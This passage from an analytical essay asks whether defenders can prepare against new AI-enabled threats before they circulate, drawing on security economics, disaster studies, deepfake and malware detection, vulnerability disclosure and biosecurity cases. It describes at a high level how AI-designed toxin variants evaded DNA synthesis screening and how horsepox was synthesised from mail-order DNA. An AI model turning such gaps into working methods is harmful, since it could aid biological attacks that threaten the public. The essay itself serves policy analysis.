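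In the example so far, only the company has lost money. Suppose each attack also costs its customers $100,000, because the thieves get their records. The company's own costs haven't changed, so it still waits. But waiting now costs the company and its customers a total of $190,000, more than the $160,000 the four defences would have cost. Chronopoulos et al. note in *Options Approach to Cybersecurity Investment* (2018) that after an attack on Britain's National Health Service, many patients had problems with their treatment, most commonly long delays. Most of that harm would not appear in the hospital's repair bills.

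Böhme and Moore likewise count only the defender's private costs. They acknowledge this and add that governments may need to step in where underinvestment harms others. They show that waiting can be rational, but this doesn't mean it is good for society. The same applies to a well-known rule from the economist Lawrence Gordon and his colleague Martin Loeb, whose 2002 model Callegaro and colleagues extend. Under either of two standard assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on preventing a breach. If the company bears only a third of the total harm, this ceiling is about 12% of society's expected loss.

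Better information helps when organisations delay defence because they are uncertain about attacks, but it does little when they delay because others would bear the losses. A company that knows exactly how an attacker will steal its customers' records may still leave the records exposed if the customers bear the loss.

### What companies plan after a breach

The models assume that defenders calculate well. Surveys of real companies help check this assumption, although most ask about plans. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) draws on a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations worldwide that were breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Of these, 64% planned to spend more on security afterwards. Over a third did not, which is surprising if attacks create demand for defence.

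In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos, Ponemon surveyed 456 of the same organisations again. This time 85% planned to spend more, after learning what the most advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. No open model could match Mythos at that point, so the organisations were responding to a capability before it circulated. IBM concludes that companies are starting to invest because of emerging threats and not only after incidents.

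If the plans turned into spending, this would be strong evidence against the claim that $e$ is zero, but a manager can tell a survey about a bigger budget without getting one approved. Every organisation in the sample had recently suffered a breach, so the answers are weak evidence about organisations that never have, which are the ones the objection mainly concerns. The plans may also have resulted from the breach and the news combined. IBM, which paid for the study, sells security products.

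IBM (2026) found that a quarter of organisations had still not adopted AI and automation in their security work, although those that had reported breach costs almost $2 million lower on average. Some of that difference probably comes from better-run companies adopting the tools first. Still, many organisations seem slow to buy an available defence with a good record, even in a year when AI-enabled attacks made up a quarter of malicious breaches.

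### Inventors and homeowners after natural disasters

Natural disasters offer better data, because they have happened many times in many places and nobody chooses where they strike. *Necessity as the Mother of Invention* (Miao and Popp, 2013) matched records of earthquakes, floods and droughts in up to 30 countries over about 25 years with patents for technologies that reduce the damage: earthquake-proof buildings, earthquake detection, flood control and drought-resistant crops. The study compared each country with itself over time and accounted for worldwide trends, national income and how many patents the country's inventors filed overall.

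Patents rose more after worse disasters. An additional 1,000 earthquake deaths led to 19–24% more patents for earthquake-proof buildings over that year and the following five. The same increase in flood deaths led to 88% more patents for flood control. An additional $1 billion in drought damage raised patents for drought-resistant crops by about 20%. The effect on earthquake detection was brief, with no clear increase over the whole period, but the effect on building technology did not weaken over time. Miao and Popp suggest that governments may revise building codes after a severe earthquake, which gives inventors a reason to keep working after the initial shock has passed.

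Disasters abroad increased patents for flood control and drought-resistant crops, but by much less than disasters at home did. Patents for earthquake-proof buildings did not rise after disasters abroad and may have fallen. This weakens the case for expecting one country's disaster to prepare others. Miao and Popp conclude that private companies are unlikely to develop new ways to adapt to climate change until the damage has occurred, and suggest that public research money could bring the work forward.

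The data don't fully support that conclusion. The method measures how far patents rise above a country's usual level after a disaster, so it cannot show that the usual level is zero. Patents for drought-resistant crops grew fairly steadily, without obvious jumps after droughts. Miao and Popp mention growing awareness of climate change and advances in biotechnology as possible reasons. If awareness was the reason, inventors were partly working ahead of the damage. Earlier work also helped later work. In flood control, a country with 10% more accumulated knowledge six years earlier produced about 2.5% more patents. Research on AI misuse done before a dangerous capability circulates may likewise speed up the response afterwards, even if nobody installs a finished defence in time.

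Homeowners respond to floods in much the same way as inventors, but their response fades. *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) uses records of every flood insurance policy in the United States. The federal government sets the prices and does not raise them because of a flood in a particular town. Detailed maps show which houses are at risk, and most towns have decades of flood records, so a new flood gives residents very little new information. If they had already taken the maps and records into account, few would change their minds.

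The share of homeowners with insurance jumped in flooded towns, peaking at 9% above its usual level, and then declined steadily. After nine years Gallagher could no longer detect any effect, possibly because residents had forgotten the flood and newcomers had never known about it. Homeowners in towns that escaped the flood but received the same local television news responded about a third as strongly. They reacted just as much to floods in places whose history of flooding was unlike their own, so they were probably reacting to the pictures and not to what the flood implied about their own risk.

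This is strong evidence for the demand-pull account, but it doesn't show that people never protect themselves in advance. The number of policies grew from about 2 million in 1980 to 5.5 million in 2007, and Gallagher calculates that 97% of the homeowners who bought insurance were not legally required to. The 9% increase comes on top of that. Insurance also differs from most security measures because it pays for damage without preventing any. Still, the decline after the peak suggests that if serious attacks are rare, people may drop the defences they bought in response to the last one.

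A simulated shock can also lead people to buy protection. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, Cai and Song (2015) had farmers play a game with simulated disasters, and the players' purchases of actual weather insurance rose by 46%. Telling farmers how likely a disaster was also had a strong effect, and for farmers who received both, the information mattered more than the game. A simulated attack on a hospital's network might similarly persuade its board to pay for defence, though replacing a hospital's computers is much harder than buying a single insurance policy.

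### Voters who pay for relief

Governments could prepare on everyone's behalf, but they need a reason to. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward preparation. They combined data on election results, disaster damage and federal spending in the country's roughly 3,100 counties for the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost their crops, from preparedness, such as flood barriers and emergency planning. The president's party gained votes in counties that received relief but, on average, gained none from spending on preparedness.

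Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004 the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief, nearly sixteen times as much. Preparedness spending fell from 28 cents per dollar of relief in the three years before the 1988 election to one cent in the three years before the 2004 election, or five cents counting firefighter grants that were mostly about terrorism.

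The spending was never zero, so these figures again show too little preparation rather than none. They also suggest a weakness in the demand-pull account, because a disaster may create demand for help without much demand for defence. Officials at the federal emergency agency told Healy and Malhotra that criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help the victims, and that this was partly why the government turned towards relief. If a cyberattack shut down a region's hospitals, voters might likewise demand compensation and emergency staff while the old computers stayed in use. The pattern has exceptions, since Healy and Malhotra also found more preparedness in places that had already suffered disasters.

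The election results fit Alexander's remark that the public hates to prepare and loves to react, but they may have another explanation. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) point out that Healy and Malhotra measured votes, not opinions. They ran two large national surveys and found that most Americans wanted more spending on prevention, even if it meant less relief or higher taxes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. Survey respondents can support prevention without having to pay for it, so Gilens and colleagues also checked real votes and found that ballot measures to fund disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

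Gilens and colleagues suspect that voters fail to reward prevention because they never hear about it. Relief follows an event that is already in the news, whereas a flood barrier gets no coverage on a dry day. Officials may make this worse. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief, a belief that would give them little reason to publicise the prevention they had funded. They also list earlier studies in which living through a disaster had no lasting effect on people's support for prevention. If that holds for attacks with AI, a first incident would do less to prepare the public than Alexander hopes, and a politician who campaigned on preparation beforehand would risk less than most politicians suppose.

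The two accounts can both be true, because voters may favour prevention in principle and still give nobody credit for it, which leaves officials with a weak incentive to pay for it. But a lack of publicity is much easier to correct than a dislike of preparation. For AI, regular reports on which hospitals and water companies had improved their defences would help by giving voters something to reward.

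### Requiring defence by law

In the cases described so far, people are free to wait. Governments can instead require protection, as they do when they make builders follow earthquake codes. They can also order DNA suppliers to screen their customers, or promise to buy a vaccine that nobody needs yet. Researchers can put pressure on a software maker by publishing flaws in its products. If measures like these work, the incentive premise describes what happens when nobody intervenes, and $e$ depends partly on policy.

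Hastings and Sethumadhavan (2025), in *Voluntary Investment, Mandatory Minimums, or Cyber Insurance*, tested a simple requirement in a computer simulation of ransomware, in which criminals lock an organisation's data and demand payment. The simulation starts with 5,000 organisations, 50 criminal gangs and 200 insurers. Each round, every gang picks 100 victims, and every organisation invests in security, buys insurance or does nothing, whichever minimises its own expected loss. They took ransoms, repair costs and the typical strength of defences from industry data. An organisation that spends 1% of its resources on security, roughly the real average, stops 28% of attacks at first. Each further increase in spending helps less, and part of the protection wears off each round.

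When organisations chose freely, most did nothing most of the time, and average protection fell almost to zero in the early rounds. Organisations spent more once the danger became obvious, but by then the gangs had grown rich enough to keep attacking. In all 100 runs, the organisations eventually lost everything. Each organisation was already making the best choice available to it on its own, so better decisions by individual managers would not have saved them.

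Hastings and Sethumadhavan then required every organisation to spend a minimum share of its resources on security in each round. At 1%, the organisations still ended with nothing, though more of their money went on security and less on ransoms. The gangs survived by attacking small, weakly protected victims, and after about 700 rounds even the strong organisations had run out of money. At 2%, the average organisation could stop more than 70% of attacks by about the tenth round, compared with about the 600th under the 1% rule. The gangs had not yet had time to build up funds and could no longer afford to attack, so the attacks stopped. Organisations kept a large part of their wealth, and they spent less on security in total than under the 1% rule because the contest ended so early.

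Minimums of 3–5% also stopped the attacks but wasted money. Compulsory insurance made almost no difference, since it changed who paid for the damage and did little to discourage the gangs.

The simulation addresses part of the demand-pull account. Each organisation has too little reason to protect itself early, because some of the benefit goes to others, who then face fewer and poorer gangs. A rule that binds everyone corrects this without waiting for a disaster. Timing matters as much as the amount of protection, since the same level saved the organisations when they reached it early but not when they reached it late. In the objection's terms, a legal minimum raises $e$, and raising it before attackers gain strength is far more effective than catching up later.

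The 2% figure comes from the main simulation, which has no economic growth, so it should not be taken as a recommendation for real budgets. When organisations could grow by 1% or more per round, they outgrew their losses even though they stopped protecting themselves. Hastings and Sethumadhavan also acknowledge that real companies do not lose all their wealth to ransomware. The simulation leaves out attacks that spread from one organisation to another, and including them would probably strengthen the case for a common minimum.

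It also assumes that money spent on security buys protection at a known rate, whatever the threat. This is reasonable for ransomware, because the gangs have been active for years and the useful precautions are well known, but it may not be for a capability that nobody outside an AI company has used. In Böhme and Moore's model, a highly uncertain defender with only one chance to buy defences bought none, because too much of the money would have gone on the wrong ones. A law can make that defender spend the money anyway, but the money will buy much more protection if someone can first find out which routes attackers are likely to take.

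## What defenders can learn before an attack and what they cannot

Defenders can look for three kinds of information about a new AI capability before anyone uses it against them. They can learn that it exists, for example that some model can now take over a company's network. They can learn which weakness it will exploit, such as a gap in the software that checks orders for synthetic DNA. And they can learn what real attacks look like in the data they monitor, such as how a cloned voice sounds over a bad phone line.

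A developer can show that a capability exists through a credible demonstration, without releasing anything. To find the weaknesses an attacker could exploit, defenders need private access to the model and usually to the threatened system as well, because they learn little about a particular hospital's computers from a test on a practice network. Samples of real attacks usually become available only after the capability circulates. How much this delay matters depends on the defence.

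| Defence | What defenders must know first | Where they can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Backup power, offline copies of records, stocks of masks | That the capability exists | A credible demonstration |
| Repairs to software, updates to DNA screening | Which weakness it exploits | Private tests with the model |
| Detectors for malware, fraud or fake video | What attacks look like | Mostly the attacks themselves |

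The objection can therefore be right about one defence and wrong about another, even when both protect against the same threat. A company that fears criminals will clone its chief executive's voice can't easily train a detector before anyone has heard the clones. But it can already tell its accountants to confirm every large payment by calling a number they have on file. This check works however good the clone is.

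### Detectors that learn from attacks

The premise about missing data is most convincing for detectors. Developers usually train a detector on many harmless and malicious examples, and it learns features that separate them. If attackers switch to new tools, their attacks may lack those features.

The clearest measurements concern deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that AI has made or altered to pass as real. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), researchers collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. They tested leading open-source detectors on this material using a measure called AUC, which is 100% for a detector that always rates a fake as more suspicious than a genuine item and 50% for one that guesses. Compared with scores on older academic collections, AUC fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and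 45% for images, and a detector that starts near 100% and loses half its score does no better than guessing.

The loss isn't always so large. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), a review of the field, lists a detector that scored about 99% on controlled collections and 80–81% on WildDeepfake, a set gathered from the internet. But commercial products also struggled with the 2024 material. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that none of them reached 90% accuracy, and that the best detectors' accuracy fell towards chance on a separate set of images that had fooled people.

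Detectors did better on the 2024 material after researchers trained them further on samples of it. This supports the objection, since nobody could have collected those samples before the fakes circulated. However, a shortage of samples explains only part of the failure. Even after the extra training, three open detectors scored between 61% and 69% accuracy, compared with 82% for the best commercial one. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) reports that better training settings raised the accuracy of the method behind one of the three by 18 points, to 81%. Engineers could have learned much of how to choose such settings before the fakes appeared.

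Defenders can also make samples themselves. For *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, Pirogov and Artemev (2025) produced more than 500,000 deepfake images with up-to-date tools and tested existing detectors on them. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60%, and the worst scored 50%. Ordinary changes, such as compressing an image, could reduce the scores significantly. Pirogov and Artemev didn't need images from real attacks to find these weaknesses. A developer that is withholding a new image model could let detector makers run the same kind of test and train on the results. The detector makers still wouldn't know which other tools criminals would combine with the model or how they would edit the images, so the detectors would probably lose some accuracy once the model circulated.

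Makers of malware detectors have had real attacks to learn from for decades, but what they learn goes out of date. *LAMDA* (2025) assembled 12 years of Android apps, trained detectors on some years and tested them on others. The detectors did worse as the gap between training and testing grew, with an especially sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. False alarms stayed rare, so the errors were mostly failures to catch new malware. *McNdroid* (2026) is a similar test, with 858,859 apps and 1,354 families of malware. Its main addition is several kinds of data for each app, covering both what its files contain and what it does when it runs, so that researchers can see whether malware has changed its behaviour or only its appearance.

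The usual remedy is for experts to label new samples regularly and retrain the detector on them. *Trident* (2026) calls this effective but slow and costly, and *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that correct labels typically arrive late. Attackers also study the defence, and *Trident* cites research showing that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools. If defenders finished and published a detector in advance, attackers could test their programs against it.

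It therefore makes little sense to demand a finished detector before release, as Marks does for a model that can write expert scam e-mails. A more realistic readiness condition would set how quickly detector makers must be able to collect and label new samples and retrain on them once attacks begin. They can build and rehearse that process while the model is still private.

The formula for the exposure window needs a small change to allow for work that has to wait. Of the $D$ months of work that a defence needs, let $D_c$ be the part that defenders can do only with samples from circulation. The window becomes

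$$W = \max(D_c,\; D - e(R - K)),$$

so it never falls below $D_c$, however long the developer withholds the model. Suppose that $D$ is 18 months and $D_c$ is three. After a six-month delay, the window is 12 months if defenders worked at full pace and 16.5 months if they worked at quarter pace, the same as without the change. At quarter pace, defenders would run out of useful early work only after five years. For a defence like this, the missing samples hardly matter over the delays that anyone expects. If nearly all the work is retraining, $D_c$ is close to $D$, and the strong form of the objection is nearly right.

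The premise about data also depends on circulation producing attacks that defenders can learn from. Banks and app stores are attacked constantly, but DNA companies aren't. James Diggans, head of biosecurity at the DNA maker Twist Bioscience, said in Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. A DNA company that waited to learn from real attacks might wait decades, and the first one could be a catastrophe.

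### A private test of DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order check the sequence for known hazards, and many also check the customer. In late 2023, while preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft found that open-source AI tools for designing proteins could produce variants of a well-known toxin that the companies' screening software might miss. In a Microsoft Research podcast, they and two colleagues recount asking two large DNA makers, Twist and Integrated DNA Technologies, to run thousands of these variants through their software, which failed to catch them. The test needed both sides, since Microsoft had the designs and the companies had the software. A White House biosecurity official called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, a computing term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about.

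The researchers disclosed the gap only to people who could repair it. Wittmann says that all the major screening platforms had a first repair within a week or two. But software that caught variants of one toxin might still miss variants of others, so the group widened the test to 72 proteins (62 toxins and ten viral proteins) and generated roughly 76,000 variants. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the confidential work with outside partners took ten months. In about July 2024, the group told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, about the gap and where to get the updated software. A preliminary paper followed in December 2024, and *Science* published the full study in October 2025.

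Before the updates, detection varied widely between tools, and one flagged only about 23% of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*. After the updates, the tools caught an average of 72% of all variants. They caught 97% of the variants most likely to work like the original protein, as Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The 97% figure matters more, because a variant that doesn't work is probably harmless. But it depends on computer predictions of which variants would work, and the researchers didn't make any of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the predictions are right.

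This is the best counterexample to the two premises about information. Without any known attack of this kind, defenders learned that the capability existed, which weakness it exploited and how well their repairs worked. It also counts against the incentive premise, at least in this industry. Diggans says his first response was "gratitude and excitement". But the companies only had to update some software, and Microsoft had already done much of the work to find the problem.

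A supporter of the objection could reply that the design tools were already public, so the capability was circulating in 2023 and Microsoft withheld only the news that someone could use the tools in this way. The case therefore shows that defences can improve before an attack, but not that they can improve before the capability circulates. Public access may even have helped, because Microsoft needed nobody's permission to run the tools. But the test didn't require the rest of the public to have them, and a developer with a private model could have taken the same question to the same two companies.

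The repair probably won't last. Every variant in the study was based on a protein that experts already knew to be dangerous. Wittmann expects AI to design useful proteins unlike any that exist, and screening software will then have to predict what an unfamiliar protein does. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, since the tools it used were already two years old by the time of the podcast. eWeek points out that some DNA sellers don't screen orders at all, and better software won't change that unless a law or a large customer requires them to use it.

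Deciding what to publish took much longer than repairing the software: a year and a half to nearly two years, by Wittmann's estimate. Some experts told the group never to share information of this kind, while others said that nobody could build defences without it. The group published the main results and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that checks who is asking for them and why. Only a less detailed preliminary paper was available in January 2025, but Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says that scientists who had signed commitments on responsible protein design already found it much more convincing than earlier warnings because it contained data. This suggests that a demonstration can be credible without including everything needed to repeat it.

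### The horsepox dispute

Virologists at the University of Alberta, led by David Evans, also showed that a biological safeguard was weaker than people thought, but they published their method. In January 2018, they described in a scientific journal how they had built the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox doesn't infect people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a worldwide campaign eradicated it. The only official stocks are in two laboratories, one American and one Russian. Evans's work implied that someone might eventually make smallpox without getting into either laboratory.

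Futurism's *Researchers Brought Back a Pox Virus Using Mail-Order DNA* reported that Evans hoped to develop better vaccines and cancer treatments, and also wanted to prove that horsepox could be synthesised. In *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) argue that their paper did not create the danger, because other scientists had reconstructed the polio virus in 2002 and the World Health Organization (WHO) had already discussed what synthetic biology meant for smallpox. They add that experts could work from earlier publications, and that anyone without advanced training would struggle to use the new one. Four Canadian federal agencies evaluated the paper at their request. Noyce and Evans think that attempts to stop a technology always fail, so governments should control its dangerous products and educate people about the risks so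 that they can plan for them. Thiel (2018), who had an interest in the matter as the paper's academic editor, agrees in *Synthetic viruses* that it made no major difference to the likelihood of smallpox returning.

Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, argues that wanting to show something is possible does not justify this kind of experiment. The same reasoning would justify creating almost any new pandemic risk to prove that it exists. He also thinks the people best placed to judge the risk heard about the work too late. Evans belonged to the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but it learned of the work only after he had finished. An earlier discussion might have made the synthesis unnecessary, because the CDC, the American public health agency, later said it would have shared its own strain of horsepox.

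Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, focuses on who learned something new. An information hazard is true information that can cause harm when it spreads. Esvelt thinks the paper told people familiar with synthetic biology little, because they already knew that viruses of this size were within reach, but news reports explained the implications to everyone else. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist quoted in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Scientists recreate extinct virus sparking concern*, had the same worry about people who might want to misuse the method and "might have never known about that". But the ministers who pay for vaccines and write the rules aren't synthetic biologists either, and a warning that reaches them through the newspapers will also reach everyone else.

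If the horsepox paper was meant to warn defenders, it worked slowly at best. Esvelt hoped that it would lead to better screening of DNA orders, which was voluntary and left about 20% of the market unchecked. He proposed a shared system covering almost all commercial orders, and a government subsidy of about $500 million a year to make screened DNA cheaper than unscreened DNA. Two years later, a company made another relative of smallpox, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* covered it in *A biotech firm made a smallpox-like virus on purpose* (2020), whose headline added that nobody seemed to care. Epstein's *Private-Sector Research Could Pose a Pandemic Risk* (2023) still used horsepox to argue for action on privately funded research. The American government published new guidance on screening in 2023 and tied research money to it in 2024. The horsepox paper may have contributed to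 these measures, but they came five and six years after it, and Diggans doesn't mention it when he describes them.

Who heard first explains only part of the difference between the two cases. DNA companies could repair their software within weeks, but a population's vulnerability to smallpox can't be fixed that way. Microsoft also had to persuade only a few companies, while Evans's warning called for action by governments around the world.

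*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) accepts that a dangerous discovery can do good by alerting people to a threat. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Some experts thought this useful because it showed that a vaccine alone might not stop an altered smallpox virus, and it prompted work on drugs. But public concern can also give attackers ideas. The paper cites evidence that al-Qaeda began its bioterrorism programme because of American concern about the subject.

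They also describe a case in which secrecy probably slowed the defence, much as the objection predicts. In 2013 researchers announced what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, which severely limited the number of laboratories that could look for one. When other laboratories eventually received samples of the bacteria, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Defenders had needed access, but laboratories could provide it by sharing samples with each other, without giving access to everyone.

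Lewis and colleagues recommend disclosing dangerous information in whatever way most favours defenders over attackers. The best way depends on who the attackers are. If they are few and highly skilled, they have probably made the discovery already, so publishing it does little harm. If they are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy discovery may give them something they couldn't have found themselves. Commey's point about opportunists is the same reasoning applied to open weights.

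### Targets and unforeseen uses

Private tests can show that a capability exists, find weaknesses in systems that defenders let testers examine, and measure whether a repair works. They can also supply some of the samples a detector needs. But they reveal much less about what attackers will decide to do.

An attacker's choice of target depends on money, grudges and which targets other people have already protected. The British banks that introduced PINs did not foresee how quickly thieves would turn to foreign cash machines, and they could not have learned this by testing the PINs further. Similarly, a developer can measure how well its model breaks into hospital networks without learning whether criminals will prefer hospitals to schools.

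This ignorance matters little if a defence covers every target in the same way. A DNA company can refuse an order for a toxin without knowing whom the customer wants to poison. But it matters a great deal when defenders have to ration their effort, as a water company does when it can afford to replace only a few of its old machines each year. Even after thorough testing, the water company still has reason to hold back some of its budget until the first attacks. It can still use the preparation period to fix the weaknesses that almost any intruder would try.

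Unforeseen uses are a harder problem, because testers can look only for uses that occur to them. Scientists use protein design tools to develop medicines, and two people at another company found the gap in DNA screening because they wanted an example for a workshop. Someone testing those tools before their release might well have missed it. Marks was thinking of this kind of failure when he doubted that evaluators could find all of a model's harms in advance. One reason to give outsiders access during the preparation period is that more testers with more varied backgrounds would find more of these harms, though nobody can tell how many would remain.

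Defenders can prepare for such discoveries without predicting them. Alexanian wants AI developers to have an established way to report a newly found danger, before publishing it, to the people who must respond. Microsoft had to improvise one, starting with a message to the chief executive of Twist. With an established channel, defenders could start work sooner after somebody notices a new use, if that person is willing to tell them.

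## Whether publishing software flaws makes companies fix them

In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, the security expert Bruce Schneier defends full disclosure, which means publishing the details of a software flaw at once. He writes that researchers first reported flaws privately to software companies, many of which ignored the reports and sometimes threatened to sue. Researchers later announced that a flaw existed but withheld the details. Companies would then call the flaw "theoretical" until a hacker built a working attack, and quickly release a fix after that. According to Schneier, companies began fixing flaws routinely only when researchers published the full details.

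His economic explanation is that most of the harm from a flaw falls on users, so the maker treats it as a public relations problem, which publication makes worse.

This history helps to separate the objection's premises. A private report gave the maker data and a concrete threat, but the maker still did nothing, so it lacked an incentive. Bad publicity could provide one without an attack. But publishing the details also helped attackers, so it is hard to tell how much of the response came from embarrassment and how much from fear of attacks. Schneier is recalling events in the field and gives no figures.

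Rich (2007) replied in *How Full Disclosure is Like Torture* that publishing a flaw before telling the maker helps attackers more than defenders. Most users lack the time or skill to protect themselves, so they have to wait for the maker to fix the flaw anyway.

### Pressure from a deadline

In coordinated disclosure, which Marks borrowed from cryptographers, the finder of a flaw tells the maker first and publishes only after a deadline. This keeps much of the pressure on the maker, at less risk to users. Schneier accepts that the threat of publication works almost as well as publication itself, but only while researchers are willing to carry it out. *"Faux" Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2006) had already made a similar point against him, arguing that makers respond to the threat and to its likely effect on their customers.

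The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. A notice quoted by Google Project Zero (2019) gives the maker 90 days to release a fix. If a fix reaches users in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give people time to install it. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* cuts the 90 days to seven if attackers are already using the flaw, because secrecy then protects users much less.

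When Google started its Project Zero team in 2014, some repairs took more than six months. By January 2020, according to Google, software makers were fixing nearly 98% of the flaws the team reported within its 90-day deadline. Google had no comparison group of makers without a deadline, and companies were taking security more seriously in those years for other reasons. Still, the figure shows that makers can usually finish a repair before the public hears about the flaw.

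### Faster patches and earlier attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) measured how public disclosure of a flaw affects the time software makers take to release a patch, a repair that users can install. They combined a public database with records from CERT, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. At any given moment, a maker that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public.

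This gives a very rough value for $e$, the pace of work before circulation relative to the pace after it. If makers patch public flaws 2.5 times as fast as private ones, $e$ is 0.4. The strong form of the objection requires it to be zero. Without any pressure, $e$ would probably be lower than 0.4, because many makers who heard about a flaw privately knew that CERT would normally publish it after 45 days.

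The raw data can make it look as if publishing flaws delays fixes. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted 2001 to 2003 data shared by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, and found that publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than privately disclosed ones. This may be because people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and companies fix those first. The blog post also fitted a statistical model to correct for this, but it seems to have interpreted the main coefficient in the wrong direction, so its reanalysis doesn't settle the question.

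A faster patch doesn't necessarily mean less harm, because every attacker learns about a published flaw on the first day. Suppose a maker takes 100 days to patch a flaw reported privately and 40 days to patch a public one. Let $p$ be the chance that attackers already know about the flaw. Users are exposed for an average of $100p$ days if the flaw is kept secret and for 40 days if it is published. Publication therefore reduces their exposure only if $p$ is greater than 0.4.

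In 2017 Trey Herr, Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that 15–20% of flaws have a second, independent discoverer within a year, and many of those discoverers are honest. If that is right, immediate publication usually exposed users for longer. A deadline does better, because if it gets the maker to finish in 60 days, average exposure is $60p$ days, which is less than 40 unless $p$ exceeds two thirds. These calculations leave out what users can do to protect themselves before a patch exists, such as switching off a vulnerable feature.

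The effect of publication on attackers is harder to measure. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used honeypots, decoy computers that nobody has a legitimate reason to contact. They recorded traffic to 14 honeypots during nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, and looked for attacks on 328 flaws chosen at random from a public database. Attackers tried to use only 44 of the flaws.

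Under two of their methods, publishing a flaw without a patch leads to more attacks, but the two give different results for the effect of releasing a patch later. The figures are changes in the number of attacks per honeypot per day.

| Method | Publishing an unpatched flaw | Patching a flaw that is already public |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes in average attacks | 0.74 more | 0.48 fewer |
| Regression comparing each flaw with itself over time | 0.11 more | 0.17 more |

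The data don't allow a very precise estimate. Nearly all of the 0.74 comes from three of the eight comparisons between periods. In another model, which allows for the time since publication, a patch prevents about 31 attacks a day. That is hard to believe, because public, unpatched flaws attracted an average of only 0.45 attacks a day.

In the same study, the first attack came an average of 16 days after publication when the flaw was published with a patch, and 40 days after when it was published without one. Attackers were apparently learning how to exploit flaws by studying the patches.

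Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, used far more data, with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 companies in 2006 and 2007. They compared fully disclosed flaws with flaws given limited disclosure, in which the software's maker or security companies heard first. Attacks on the fully disclosed flaws started sooner, spread faster and reached more companies. The difference was greater when many flaws came out at once, perhaps because attackers chose times when security staff were busy. But attacks on the fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same for both groups.

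On the LSE's business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure also led companies to install defences sooner, because attackers abandon a method when it stops working. They do not regard their results as a case for limited disclosure. Their inference is reasonable, but attackers could also have moved on because they had already reached the machines they wanted. Although the total number of attacks was the same, full disclosure spread them over more companies.

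The two studies of attackers therefore conflict on whether publication increases attacks or only brings them forward. The conflict may be partly due to how they count attacks. If publication moves attacks earlier, a count taken soon afterwards will be higher even if the eventual total is not.

### Makers respond more than users do

Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 study with the security company Kenna, is less favourable to publication. It covers nearly 500 organisations and flaws published between 2017 and 2020, and examines the release of working attack code, which gives attackers more than a description does. When someone released the code before a patch existed, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix these flaws, compared with 53 days for the others, and security products also started detecting the attacks later.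 There is no sign that releasing the code early sped up fixes, but it didn't necessarily cause the delay either, because these flaws may have been harder to fix in the first place.

These findings do not necessarily conflict, because Arora, Krishnan and colleagues measured how fast makers write patches, while Cyentia measured how fast organisations deal with flaws in software they use. Publicity can embarrass a software company into writing a patch without persuading its customers to install it. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracked the server software of more than 150,000 American organisations from 2000 to 2018 and found that 57% used versions with severe known flaws even though secure versions were available. Some organisations did not install an update even after news that it fixed a severe flaw, and the costs of updating affected how they responded.

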